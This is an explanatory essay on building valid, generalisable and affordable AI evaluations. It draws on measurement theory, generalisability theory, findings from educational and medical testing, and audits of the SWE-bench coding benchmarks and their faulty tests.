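# Scale, generalisability and cost in building valid AI evaluations

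## What makes an AI evaluation valid, general, scalable and affordable

An AI evaluation uses a system's behaviour on chosen tasks as evidence for a claim about that system. The most familiar form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that developers reuse across models. The term also covers red teaming (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), trials with users and audits of a single product. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies on evaluation practice, found "evaluation" used for anything from a narrow protocol for measuring performance to an assessment of systemic risk, meaning risk to society at large. Developers now publish evaluation results with new models. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for sorting models by systemic risk.

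Evaluation designers want results that are accurate and hold beyond the test, from an evaluation cheap enough to repeat for each new model. These aims conflict. A multiple-choice test takes an afternoon to run on a new model, but it shows little about how the model will treat a frightened person who types half a sentence. Following real patients for months shows much more, but few organisations could pay for such a study every time a developer updates a model.

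### From a construct to a claim

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers health questions and wants to claim that it is safe for patients. The company must first choose a construct, the ability or tendency that the evaluation should measure. "Safe" could mean that the chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose, that it sends people with chest pain to hospital, or that it admits when it doesn't know. The company then writes items, the individual questions or tasks, in this case by taking 200 questions from medical licensing exams. It runs the chatbot on them, perhaps several times each, since the same question can get different answers. Multiple-choice answers are graded with an answer key, and other answers by a doctor or another language model using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Finally, someone bases a claim on the score, say 86 per cent.

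Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the same chain in terms taken from political science. They start with a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "safe". Systematization narrows it to an explicit definition that connects the concept to things an observer could see and count. Operationalization turns the definition into measurement instruments (items, instructions for graders and scoring rules). Application uses the instruments to produce measurements, and interrogation checks whether the instruments and measurements are valid.

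Their worked example is measuring text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups, list linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, and define the measure as the number of times the patterns occur. They ask who should do the counting only after these steps. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to receive such text, and crowdworkers probably cost least but may need more training.

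Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instruments. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a loose definition, so each worker had to decide alone whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The health company makes the same jump if it downloads exam questions before anyone has written down what "safe" means. Writing the definition costs little compared with the other steps, and it gives patients or nurses something they can dispute, which they could not do with a scoring script. Wallach and colleagues support their case with examples and do not compare evaluations built with and without the framework. They also note that feasibility and cost often send designers back to revise the definition, which is sensible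 but can narrow the construct to whatever is cheap to count.

### Validity belongs to the claim

The usual definition of validity comes from educational testing. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidance from three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), defines it as how well theory and evidence justify what people take the scores to mean when they use them for a given purpose. On this definition, a test can be valid or invalid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made a similar point in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

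The score of 86 per cent may be good evidence that the chatbot can answer more licensing questions of the same sort, but it is much weaker evidence that the chatbot is safe for patients. Salaudeen and colleagues explain the difference by what each claim is about. Accuracy on exam questions is a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, while safety is a construct, which needs an argument to connect it to the score. The further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reduces the check to what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

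Several kinds of evidence can support a claim, and researchers have gathered some of them for the medical example. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) compared MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the US medical licensing exam, with patient records from a large academic hospital.

An evaluation has content validity if its items represent the whole domain that the claim is about. Alaa and colleagues sorted exam questions and clinical notes into 15 kinds of clinical scenario and found that MedQA overrepresents diagnosis and underrepresents treatment. Its patient descriptions also contain far fewer medical concepts than real notes, which include many details irrelevant to the decision. To support a claim about patient safety, an evaluation would need items on dosage, side effects and when to seek urgent care,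 including some with missing or irrelevant information.

Criterion validity concerns whether the score tracks an outside measure that people already have reason to trust. For each exam question, Alaa and colleagues found ten physician notes in which the correct answer (a drug or a diagnosis) appeared in the doctor's own assessment and plan, and they asked the models to make the corresponding decision. GPT-4 scored 0.71 on MedQA and 0.28 on the real cases. They also computed

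α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching exam question),

which would be close to 1 if success on the exam carried over to the ward. For GPT-4 it was 0.29, so a correct exam answer told the researchers almost nothing extra about the matching case. Their general verdict, that α is little better than plain accuracy on real cases, suits GPT-4 better than some of the others: for a model called Orpomed the figure rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

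An evaluation has construct validity if its scores differ because the models differ in the intended ability. Evaluators check whether the scores correlate with other measures of the same ability and not with measures of unrelated ones. The evidence from the hospital counts against MedQA's construct validity. Llama 3 came sixth of seven models on the exam but first on the real cases, and the two rankings of the seven models are almost unrelated.

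External validity is whether a result holds in other places, with other people and at other times. The hospital data are limited in this respect because they come from one centre and doctors wrote the notes. Even a model that did well on them might fail with a patient who leaves out a key symptom.

Several things besides weak validity could have lowered the real-case scores. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, the notes came without answer options, and Alaa and colleagues concede that matching cases by their answer may be a crude way to find similar patients. The models are also a few generations old. The experiment is better evidence that researchers can test a benchmark's validity than of how far today's models fall short in hospitals.

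Theorists disagree about how these kinds of evidence relate. Shepard (2016) describes a consensus, rooted in reforms of the 1970s, against assigning one type of validity to each type of test. A licensing exam, for example, cannot rest on content evidence alone. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the kinds distinct, add a fifth for the consequences of using a score, and prioritise them according to the claim being made. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom rejects the premise and treats validity as a fact about the test, which is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, defines validity by Borsboom's condition and recommends gathering evidence to check whether it holds, since the cause of the scores cannot be determined from the scores alone.

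The claim-centred view is practical for anyone with a limited budget. Salaudeen and colleagues note that nobody can build a new evaluation for every claim, but on their view an imperfect benchmark can still support a narrower claim.

### Reliability and generalisability

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement. A score that varies widely cannot support much of a claim, but a reliable score can still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from run to run. Its items were copied from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that trained on that site, so the benchmark consistently measures memory of particular solutions.

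The chapter puts the problem in an equation. With the subscripts for models and items left out, a model's result on one item is

Y = λθ + γN + z,

where θ is the ability of interest, N is some other trait of the model that affects many items (a habit of picking option A, or memory of the source), and z is whatever is peculiar to that item. The weights λ and γ say how strongly the item depends on each. Adding items makes the z terms average out. It does nothing about N, because N pushes on many items at once. If evaluators know what N is they can sometimes remove it, for example by shuffling the order of the answer options, but if they do not know, a single benchmark cannot separate it from ability. So the cheapest way of improving an evaluation, making it longer, improves reliability and may leave validity where it was.

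Generalisability is how far a result holds for tasks, graders, users and settings that nobody tested. It overlaps with external validity, but researchers can often estimate parts of it by changing the graders or tasks and measuring how much the score changes. Generalisability theory is the statistical method for doing this. Any claim that a result generalises has to specify what it generalises to. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) suggest writing every evaluation in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The population is easy to neglect. If a company wants to know how often its search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use, but samples from a red team's attacks, it will vastly overestimate the rate. In the health example, the score comes from licensing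 questions, but the claim is about messages from patients. Inferring performance in real use from performance on test-like tasks is called extrapolation.

### Four costs

Scalability is how cheaply an evaluator can extend an evaluation to more items, models and repetitions. It depends less on the total cost than on which costs recur. Building the items is mostly a one-time cost. Running the model and grading its answers are recurring costs, and a budget for one model omits the expense of repeating both for every new model.

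The figures below are invented. The health company replaces the exam questions with 200 realistic ones that call for free-text answers. It pays doctors $150 an hour to write them, and each question takes an hour to write and check. The chatbot answers each question five times, at 5 cents an answer, and a doctor needs six minutes to grade each answer. Alternatively, a model can grade the answers for 2 cents each, after doctors have checked its grades on a sample of 200.

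| Expense | How often | Doctors grade | A model grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 200 questions | Once | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Checking the model grader | Once | none | $3,000 |
| Running the chatbot (1,000 answers) | Every model | $50 | $50 |
| Grading 1,000 answers | Every model | $15,000 | $20 |
| Total for one model | | $45,050 | $33,070 |
| Total for ten models | | $180,500 | $33,700 |

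For a single model, the choice of grader changes the bill by about a quarter. Over ten models, doctors cost more than five times as much, which is why grading is the step that designers most want to automate. The saving depends on the model grader correctly judging answers from chatbots built after the doctors checked it. The company may also have to pay for writing questions more than once, because the questions may leak into training data (contamination) or the best models may all come to score near the top (saturation). Running is cheap here because the answers are short; an agent that works for hours with tools would cost much more to run.

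### The diagnosis of Weidinger and colleagues, and the comparison with drugs and cars

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that the field is split between two unsatisfactory approaches. Static benchmarks are easy to share and rerun, but they have validity problems when used to judge deployed products. Case-by-case work, such as audits and red teaming, can get closer to real conditions, but it rarely scales and does not provide systematic assessment. They cite a count in which less than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system.

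Their model for better evaluation is the testing of medicines and vehicles. A drug goes through staged tests before it reaches vulnerable patients. Regulators keep monitoring it afterwards, because side effects are nearly impossible to foresee in groups that the trials barely covered or in uses nobody planned. After Covid-19 vaccines were launched, a US database of reported adverse events helped researchers find cases of heart inflammation, and health authorities issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Such reports can also improve the earlier tests. For example, a database on medical devices revealed failures that differed by race, which led to new guidance on who should take part in trials.

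The history of car safety is mostly about how the construct of safety changed. At first the industry blamed drivers, and the remedies were lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to the "crashworthiness" of the car, and European rules later extended that idea to pedestrians and cyclists. A 1966 American law set up a federal agency that tested cars against mandatory standards, and by the early 1980s its monitoring had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres.

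The comparison is a good argument for monitoring after release, which is the only direct check on extrapolation, and for institutions, since somebody has to pay the recurring costs. Even benchmarks have become expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a large Stanford benchmark suite, cost $38,000 in commercial fees in 2022, whereas older language tests ran on a laptop in a few hours. The comparison seems weaker on speed, because a developer may replace a chatbot before a trial of it could finish, while a drug keeps its formula and a car model stays on sale for years.

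### Why general-purpose systems are harder to test

When software does only one task, that task defines the inputs it will receive. A program that sorts skin photographs into benign and suspicious will keep receiving skin photographs, and a biopsy can settle the right answer for each. Researchers could get reasonable content validity with little extra effort by testing on a held-out part of the data they had collected. Salaudeen and colleagues trace how this approach stopped working as developers began to train large models on broad data and adapt them to particular tasks, and then to release models that attempt almost any task without adaptation.

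Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose AI system, so there is no agreed population from which to draw test items. Developers tend to respond by testing abstract skills such as "reasoning", hoping these will predict usefulness in every setting. Stanford HAI observes that a valid test of an abstract skill is much harder to design than a test of one specific task. Weidinger and colleagues add that the systems' outputs vary from run to run, which makes behaviour harder to predict, and that some risks arise only over prolonged use, as when a user comes to depend on a chatbot for company. Evaluation costs more as a result, because more possible uses require more items, variable outputs require more runs, free-form answers need a grader with judgement, and effects that take months to appear cannot be seen in a single session.

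*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven choices that an evaluation's designer must make: the setting, type of task, source of inputs, style of interaction, duration, metric and scoring method. The paper then compares three evaluations of whether AI could help someone create a biological threat. The research institute RAND and the developer OpenAI both had people work with a model over many turns, and compared them with people who had only the internet. Google DeepMind's evaluators sent single prompts, written with experts, and counted problematic answers. Comparing groups of people more closely addresses the official concern that AI lowers the barrier for would-be attackers, while single prompts avoid the noise caused by differences between people. All three evaluations took place in a computer lab rather than a biological one,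 and relied on human experts to score the results.

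## Why many short questions and a few realistic tasks fail differently

Most evaluation designers face a choice between many short questions and a few long, realistic tasks, because one such task usually costs as much as many questions. Google DeepMind's single prompts are near one end of this range, and RAND's long sessions with human participants are near the other. Both kinds of test can mislead, but for different reasons, and a designer who spends more on the wrong kind may gain almost nothing.

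The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the argument from a test result to a claim into three inferences. Scoring goes from what the test-taker did to a number. Generalisation goes from that number to the average the test-taker would get over all tasks of the same kind. Extrapolation goes from that average to performance in real use. Kane and two colleagues wrote in 1999 that the argument is only as strong as its weakest inference, which therefore deserves the most attention.

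Suppose the health company is choosing between two tests of its chatbot. One is a set of 500 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. The other is a set of four simulated consultations, in which an actor plays a patient who types vague messages and leaves things out, and a doctor grades the whole conversation. The exam questions are easy to score with an answer key, and there are so many that it hardly matters which ones the company picked. Their main weakness is extrapolation to real use, because real patients do not supply four answer options. The consultations are much closer to real use, but with only four, the choice of cases can distort the score. If two of them concern asthma, and the chatbot happens to be good at asthma, the score will be too high.

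Stanford AIMS Lab notes that machine-learning researchers normally use "generalisation" for the step from a sample of items to the distribution they came from, as Kane does.

### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, quantifies Kane's generalisation step. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) applies it to hands-on tests of job performance. When an examiner watches someone work for an hour, the theory estimates how reliably that hour indicates the person's general performance across tasks, occasions, observers and settings.

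In the simplest design, every model attempts every task. (Statisticians say that models are crossed with tasks.) The evaluator then splits the variation in the results into parts and computes

coefficient = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model-by-task and residual) / n).

V(model) is the variance of the models' long-run averages, which shows how much the models really differ on this kind of task. V(model-by-task and residual) is how much the differences between models change from one task to the next. For example, one chatbot may be better than another on drug interactions but worse on chest pain. The term also includes everything else that makes a single result unpredictable, such as variation between runs. Dividing by n, the number of tasks, reflects how these effects average out over a longer test. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional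 competence*, note that examiners often treat 0.80 as the minimum.

Graders add a second source of error. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, give the formula for people whom several raters score on several tasks. With models in place of people and g graders, it becomes

coefficient = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model-by-task)/n + V(model-by-grader)/g + V(residual)/(n × g)).

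The model-by-grader term captures how much individual graders favour particular models, such as a doctor who prefers the chatbot with the warmer tone. Only adding graders reduces this term, because the same doctor brings the same preference to every task. The best split of a budget between tasks and graders therefore depends on which terms are large.

Neither formula includes task difficulty, because a hard task lowers every model's score equally and so does not change the ranking. Difficulty does matter when the claim is about a level of performance, such as "handles 90 per cent of urgent cases correctly". For such claims the theory has a stricter, "absolute" coefficient that also counts task difficulty and grader severity as error. In Shavelson and colleagues' example of a science test in California schools, testing 100 pupils per school on 5 tasks would be enough to rank the schools with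 a coefficient of about 0.80, but stating each school's level just as dependably would take 12 tasks.

### An invented example with prices

This example uses invented numbers. V(model) is 1 and the task term is 8 for both short questions and realistic tasks, so the coefficient is n / (n + 8). A model's long-run average correlates with its performance with real patients at 0.5 for short questions and 0.9 for realistic tasks.

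A real test has a limited number of items, and sampling error lowers both correlations. The coefficient is the square of the correlation between the test score and the long-run average, so

correlation with real performance = long-run correlation × √coefficient.

For two realistic tasks the coefficient is 2/10 = 0.20. Its square root is 0.45, and 0.9 × 0.45 gives 0.40. The prices in the table are $5 for a short question and $1,000 for a realistic task, including the cost of building it, testing the models and grading them.

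| Test | Coefficient | Correlation with real performance | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short questions | 0.86 | 0.46 | $250 |
| 500 short questions | 0.98 | 0.50 | $2,500 |
| 5,000 short questions | 0.998 | 0.50 | $25,000 |
| 2 realistic tasks | 0.20 | 0.40 | $2,000 |
| 4 realistic tasks | 0.33 | 0.52 | $4,000 |
| 8 realistic tasks | 0.50 | 0.64 | $8,000 |
| 32 realistic tasks | 0.80 | 0.80 | $32,000 |

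Short questions are the better choice for a company with up to about $3,000 to spend. Fifty of them cost a quarter as much as one realistic task and predict real performance better than two realistic tasks do. But however many short questions the company uses, their correlation with real performance won't exceed 0.5, and going from 500 questions to 5,000 raises it by less than 0.004 for $22,500. Adding realistic tasks keeps raising the correlation, but each gain costs more. Going from 4 tasks to 8 adds 0.12 for $4,000, while going from 8 to 32 adds 0.17 for $24,000, about four times as much per 0.01 gained.

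The company can also detect only one of the two failures from the test results themselves. It can tell from a coefficient of 0.33 that four consultations are too few. But a coefficient of 0.98 looks excellent, and the company couldn't tell from the answers to the 500 questions that they predict real performance poorly. To find that out, it would need results from real use, or at least from something close to it.

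The long-run correlation of 0.5 affects the choice more than any other number in the example. If it were 0.8, 500 short questions would reach 0.79 for $2,500, and the company would need about 28 realistic tasks, costing $28,000 in total, to match them. Designers who argue about realism as a matter of principle are often disagreeing about the size of this correlation, which few of them have measured.

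### What educational testers found

American schools faced the same choice around 1990. Reformers wanted to replace multiple-choice tests with "performance assessments", in which pupils carried out an investigation or solved an open-ended problem. People worried that raters would disagree about such complex work, and Shavelson and colleagues examined whether raters did.

In the science study, pupils aged about 10 to 12 tested which paper towel absorbs the most water, used batteries and bulbs to work out what was inside sealed "mystery boxes", and ran experiments on whether woodlice prefer damp or dry places. The report also uses a mathematics study, the California science test, and tests of US Navy machinists and Marine Corps riflemen. The riflemen's 35 tasks included giving CPR and establishing a landing zone for helicopters.

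Raters contributed very little error. People who did well on one task often did badly on the next, and this person-by-task variation was the main source of error. It made up between 48 and 82 per cent of all variation in the five studies.

| Study | Coefficient with one task and one rater | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science test | 0.32 | 8 |
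| Navy machinists | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 0.12 | 35 |

The task term of 8 in the invented example gives a one-task coefficient of 0.11, which is pessimistic but close to the figure for the Marines. The Marine figure was low even though examiners checked as many as 36 steps in a single task, so scoring a task in more detail does not necessarily help much.

Some reformers replied that the tasks differed too much and that testers should make them more alike. Shavelson and colleagues answered that near-identical tasks might no longer represent the subject. Even the six mystery boxes, which were about as similar as tasks can be, produced large variation. Similarly, a benchmark designer can raise the coefficient by limiting the items to one format and one topic, but the benchmark then measures a narrower ability.

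Part of the task effect may have been an effect of the day. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up from 1999, takes up an objection by Cronbach and three colleagues that pupils usually do each task only once, so a bad task and a bad day look the same in the data. The 1993 report already contained a hint of this. When 26 pupils repeated two of the science tasks after five months, the largest source of variation (59 per cent) was change between the occasions in pupils' relative success on the two tasks. Testers would need many observations either way, but they might get some of them by repeating tasks instead of writing new ones.

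The science study also bears on extrapolation, because the same pupils did two of the tasks under four methods of assessment: direct observation, a notebook write-up of the hands-on work, a computer simulation, and short questions about the task. Average scores out of six ranged from 1.85 on the short questions to 3.90 in the simulation, so a fixed pass mark would have been harder to reach with some methods than with others. Notebook scores agreed well with the observers' scores (correlations of 0.84 and 0.71), which made notebooks a reasonable, cheap substitute for observers. For two methods picked at random, however, the expected correlation was only 0.42.

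Shavelson and colleagues concluded from this that the methods do not converge and may measure different aspects of achievement. Their variances seem to support a milder conclusion, because the 0.42 is for an average over only two tasks, and task noise lowers it. With an unlimited number of tasks, the same formula gives 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.14), or about 0.86, although this estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only two tasks. An evaluator who finds a low correlation between a cheap test and a realistic one should check how many realistic tasks there were before blaming the cheap test.

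Some evidence favours cheap multiple-choice questions over written answers. In *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993) analysed the chemistry and US history Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils can take for college credit. They found that the written answers added little information beyond the multiple-choice questions. They used item response modelling, which infers an underlying ability from the pattern of answers. If written answers also draw on a separate skill, an analysis that allows for only one ability will treat that skill as noise and undervalue them. In *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests*, Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016) still called the evidence equivocal on whether the two formats measure the same thing. Wainer and Thissen (1992), in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed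 Response Test Scores*, expected future exams to mix the formats anyway, and worked out how to combine the scores efficiently.

Medical educators have compared how reliable different test formats are for the same number of hours of testing. The figures below come from Cees van der Vleuten's slides, *Assessment as an optimization problem*, and show reliability on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
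|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Patient management problem (a full simulated case) | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Clinical stations with simulated patients | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Examiner observes a real consultation, then asks questions | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

A patient management problem needs more than four hours to be as reliable as two hours of multiple-choice questions. Observing real consultations has the highest figures in the table. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against naming a best format, since each row comes from a single study and the designs differed. They conclude that reliability depends on sampling enough cases and examiners, and much less on standardising the test. Clinical stations became reliable mainly because candidates moved quickly through many short encounters with different examiners. By this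 account, realistic tests are noisy because they include so few cases. An hour with an examiner in the room presumably also costs far more than an hour of machine-marked questions, which the table doesn't show.

Realism does not guarantee validity either. Patient management problems looked like clinical work but broke it into isolated steps, and van der Vleuten and Schuwirth report that the problems were poor at detecting differences in expertise. A designer therefore has to check the 0.9 in the invented example, just like the 0.5.

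Van der Vleuten (1996), in *The assessment of professional competence*, put the whole compromise into one expression:

U = R × V × E × A × C.

The usefulness of a test is the product of its reliability, validity, educational impact, acceptability to the people involved, and cost, each weighted according to the test's purpose. Cost has to be expressed as affordability, so that a cheaper test scores higher. Because the terms multiply, a test with no validity is useless however cheap and reliable it is. A licensing exam and a practice quiz would get different weights, and so would a decision to release a model and a weekly check during its development. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth say the expression is a way of thinking about trade-offs and was never meant for calculation. The slides go further and describe trying to optimise everything in a single test as a dead end.

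### Where models differ from pupils

Time limited how many tasks the schools could use. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that a dependable score from the California tasks would take two and a half hours per pupil. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and an evaluator can rerun it on the same task from a fresh start, which makes it fairly easy to separate the effect of the task from that of the occasion. The main limit on how many realistic tasks an AI evaluation can use is therefore the price of building, running and grading them.

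AI evaluators usually have fewer test-takers to work with. The mathematics study had 105 pupils and the main science study had 186, whereas an AI evaluation may compare ten models. Even if those ten were independent draws from a normal distribution and their long-run averages were known exactly, the 95 per cent interval for V(model) would run from about half the estimate to more than three times it. The correlation with real performance would also be very uncertain, since an observed value of 0.5 across ten models is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.86. Models are also not independent draws, because many share training data and methods, and several may be versions of one system. Ten models can therefore provide much less information than ten pupils.

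Similarity between models also lowers the coefficient itself. If the leading models differ so little that V(model) is 0.25 instead of 1, while the task term stays at 8, a coefficient of 0.80 requires 128 tasks instead of 32. The task term might shrink too, if similar models fail on the same tasks. For the 26 pupils who repeated the science tasks, the coefficient with one task, one rater and one occasion was only 0.04, partly because nearly all of them did well and so differed little. Adding a few old, weak models to a comparison raises V(model) and therefore the coefficient, but the test is no better at separating the leading models from each other.

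A company with a single chatbot may not need to tell better models from worse ones. It is claiming that its chatbot performs at a certain level, so the error that matters is the uncertainty in the chatbot's average score, including uncertainty from whether the sampled tasks happened to be easy or hard. The company can estimate this uncertainty from the chatbot's results on enough tasks, but it can't tell from those results whether the tasks predict what happens with patients.

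## Writing test items in bulk

The health company pays its doctors $150 an hour, so $5 per question buys two minutes of a doctor's time. A company that wants thousands of questions at that price needs cheaper ways to write them. Designers restrict the answers to a form that a program can check, collect material that people produced for other purposes, reuse older benchmarks, or ask a language model to write the items. Any of these methods can change what the score measures, and adding more items made in the same way won't correct that.

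### How designers define and justify their benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how carefully their designers had treated validity. They started with 46,114 papers from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded how the designers had defined the construct, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

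About 78 per cent of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8 per cent of those definitions as contested. Roughly 59 per cent of the benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. Contested definitions were often found in alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness". A contested definition can be acceptable if the designer chooses one meaning and states it, but it causes trouble when people who read the score have another meaning in mind.

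In 46.6 per cent of the papers, there was no evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its construct. The reviewers accepted even weak evidence, such as a designer's suggestion that the benchmark captured users' intentions better than other benchmarks did. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The choice of tasks shows the pressure for cheap items. About 81 per cent of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact matching with a key, and 41 per cent used only that method. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. One in eight took all its items from datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of reusing such items with AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that pupils can handle on paper, so a good score would not predict performance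 on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the construct, keep other skills out of the score, sample tasks that represent the whole range, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They also recommend preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically, analysing errors and arguing explicitly for the benchmark's validity. Several of these steps cost little. Better sampling may save money, because a small, well-chosen set can support a claim better than a large one chosen for convenience.

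Keeping other skills out of the score takes more work. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of how well models solve school mathematics problems. But a model that reasons soundly can still fail an item by misreading the question or making an arithmetic error. They suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program would evaluate.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential.

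### What an answer key leaves out

A program can grade an answer only if somebody could specify the right answer in advance. The health company can write a key for "Which drug should this patient receive?" but not easily for "chest feels weird since gym", because a good reply might ask about the pain or send the person to hospital, in any number of wordings. If the company insists on a key, it will either drop such messages or add four answer options, which changes the task. Either way, the test no longer covers how the chatbot handles a vague message.

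SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, avoids part of this difficulty by running the model's code. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including 850 from the web framework Django. The benchmark's designers only had to collect existing problems and tests. Each problem began as a real report of a bug or a missing feature. A programmer fixed it and added tests, and the project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept) merged the fix.

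The model receives the original report and the code from before the fix. It edits the code without seeing the tests, and a program then runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the human fix and should now pass. The other set passed before the fix and should still pass, which guards against damage to the rest of the software. The model gets credit only if every test passes. It can solve the problem in its own way, so the task is much more open than a multiple-choice question, but the tests check only how the code behaves.

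METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined what the tests leave out. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. To check how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged. They accepted 68 per cent of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 per cent into 50 per cent.

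After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points). They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor style or not following the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. Others were for breaking other code or not solving the reported problem, which better tests could have caught.

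METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

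### Faulty tests in SWE-bench and its successors

Tests can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench uses tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix, and they had no reason to allow for every other solution. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the faulty problems. Three software engineers, from a group of 93 according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the 500 were still faulty, and now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

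OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required details that were not available to the model. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. The human fix behind one mathematics problem had dealt with three reports, but the model was given only one of them. The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

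The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which the auditors chose because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. That share is still well above Epoch's estimate, and it may be too low, because the tests for the other 362 problems might accept wrong solutions. o3's success on those problems is good evidence that their tests accept some correct ones. If the 82 problems were impossible to pass, the highest achievable score would be about 84 per cent. The best model at the time scored 80.9 per cent.

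OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI released this harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Its designers again used a program to extract tasks from the histories of software projects. Within eight months, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported another audit in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher then judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.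 Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so some of those may be broken too.

The engineers and the agents differed most about tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. Such tests inflate scores. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an extreme case from a study of ten agent benchmarks, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. A designer can check for this with little effort by running an agent that does nothing.

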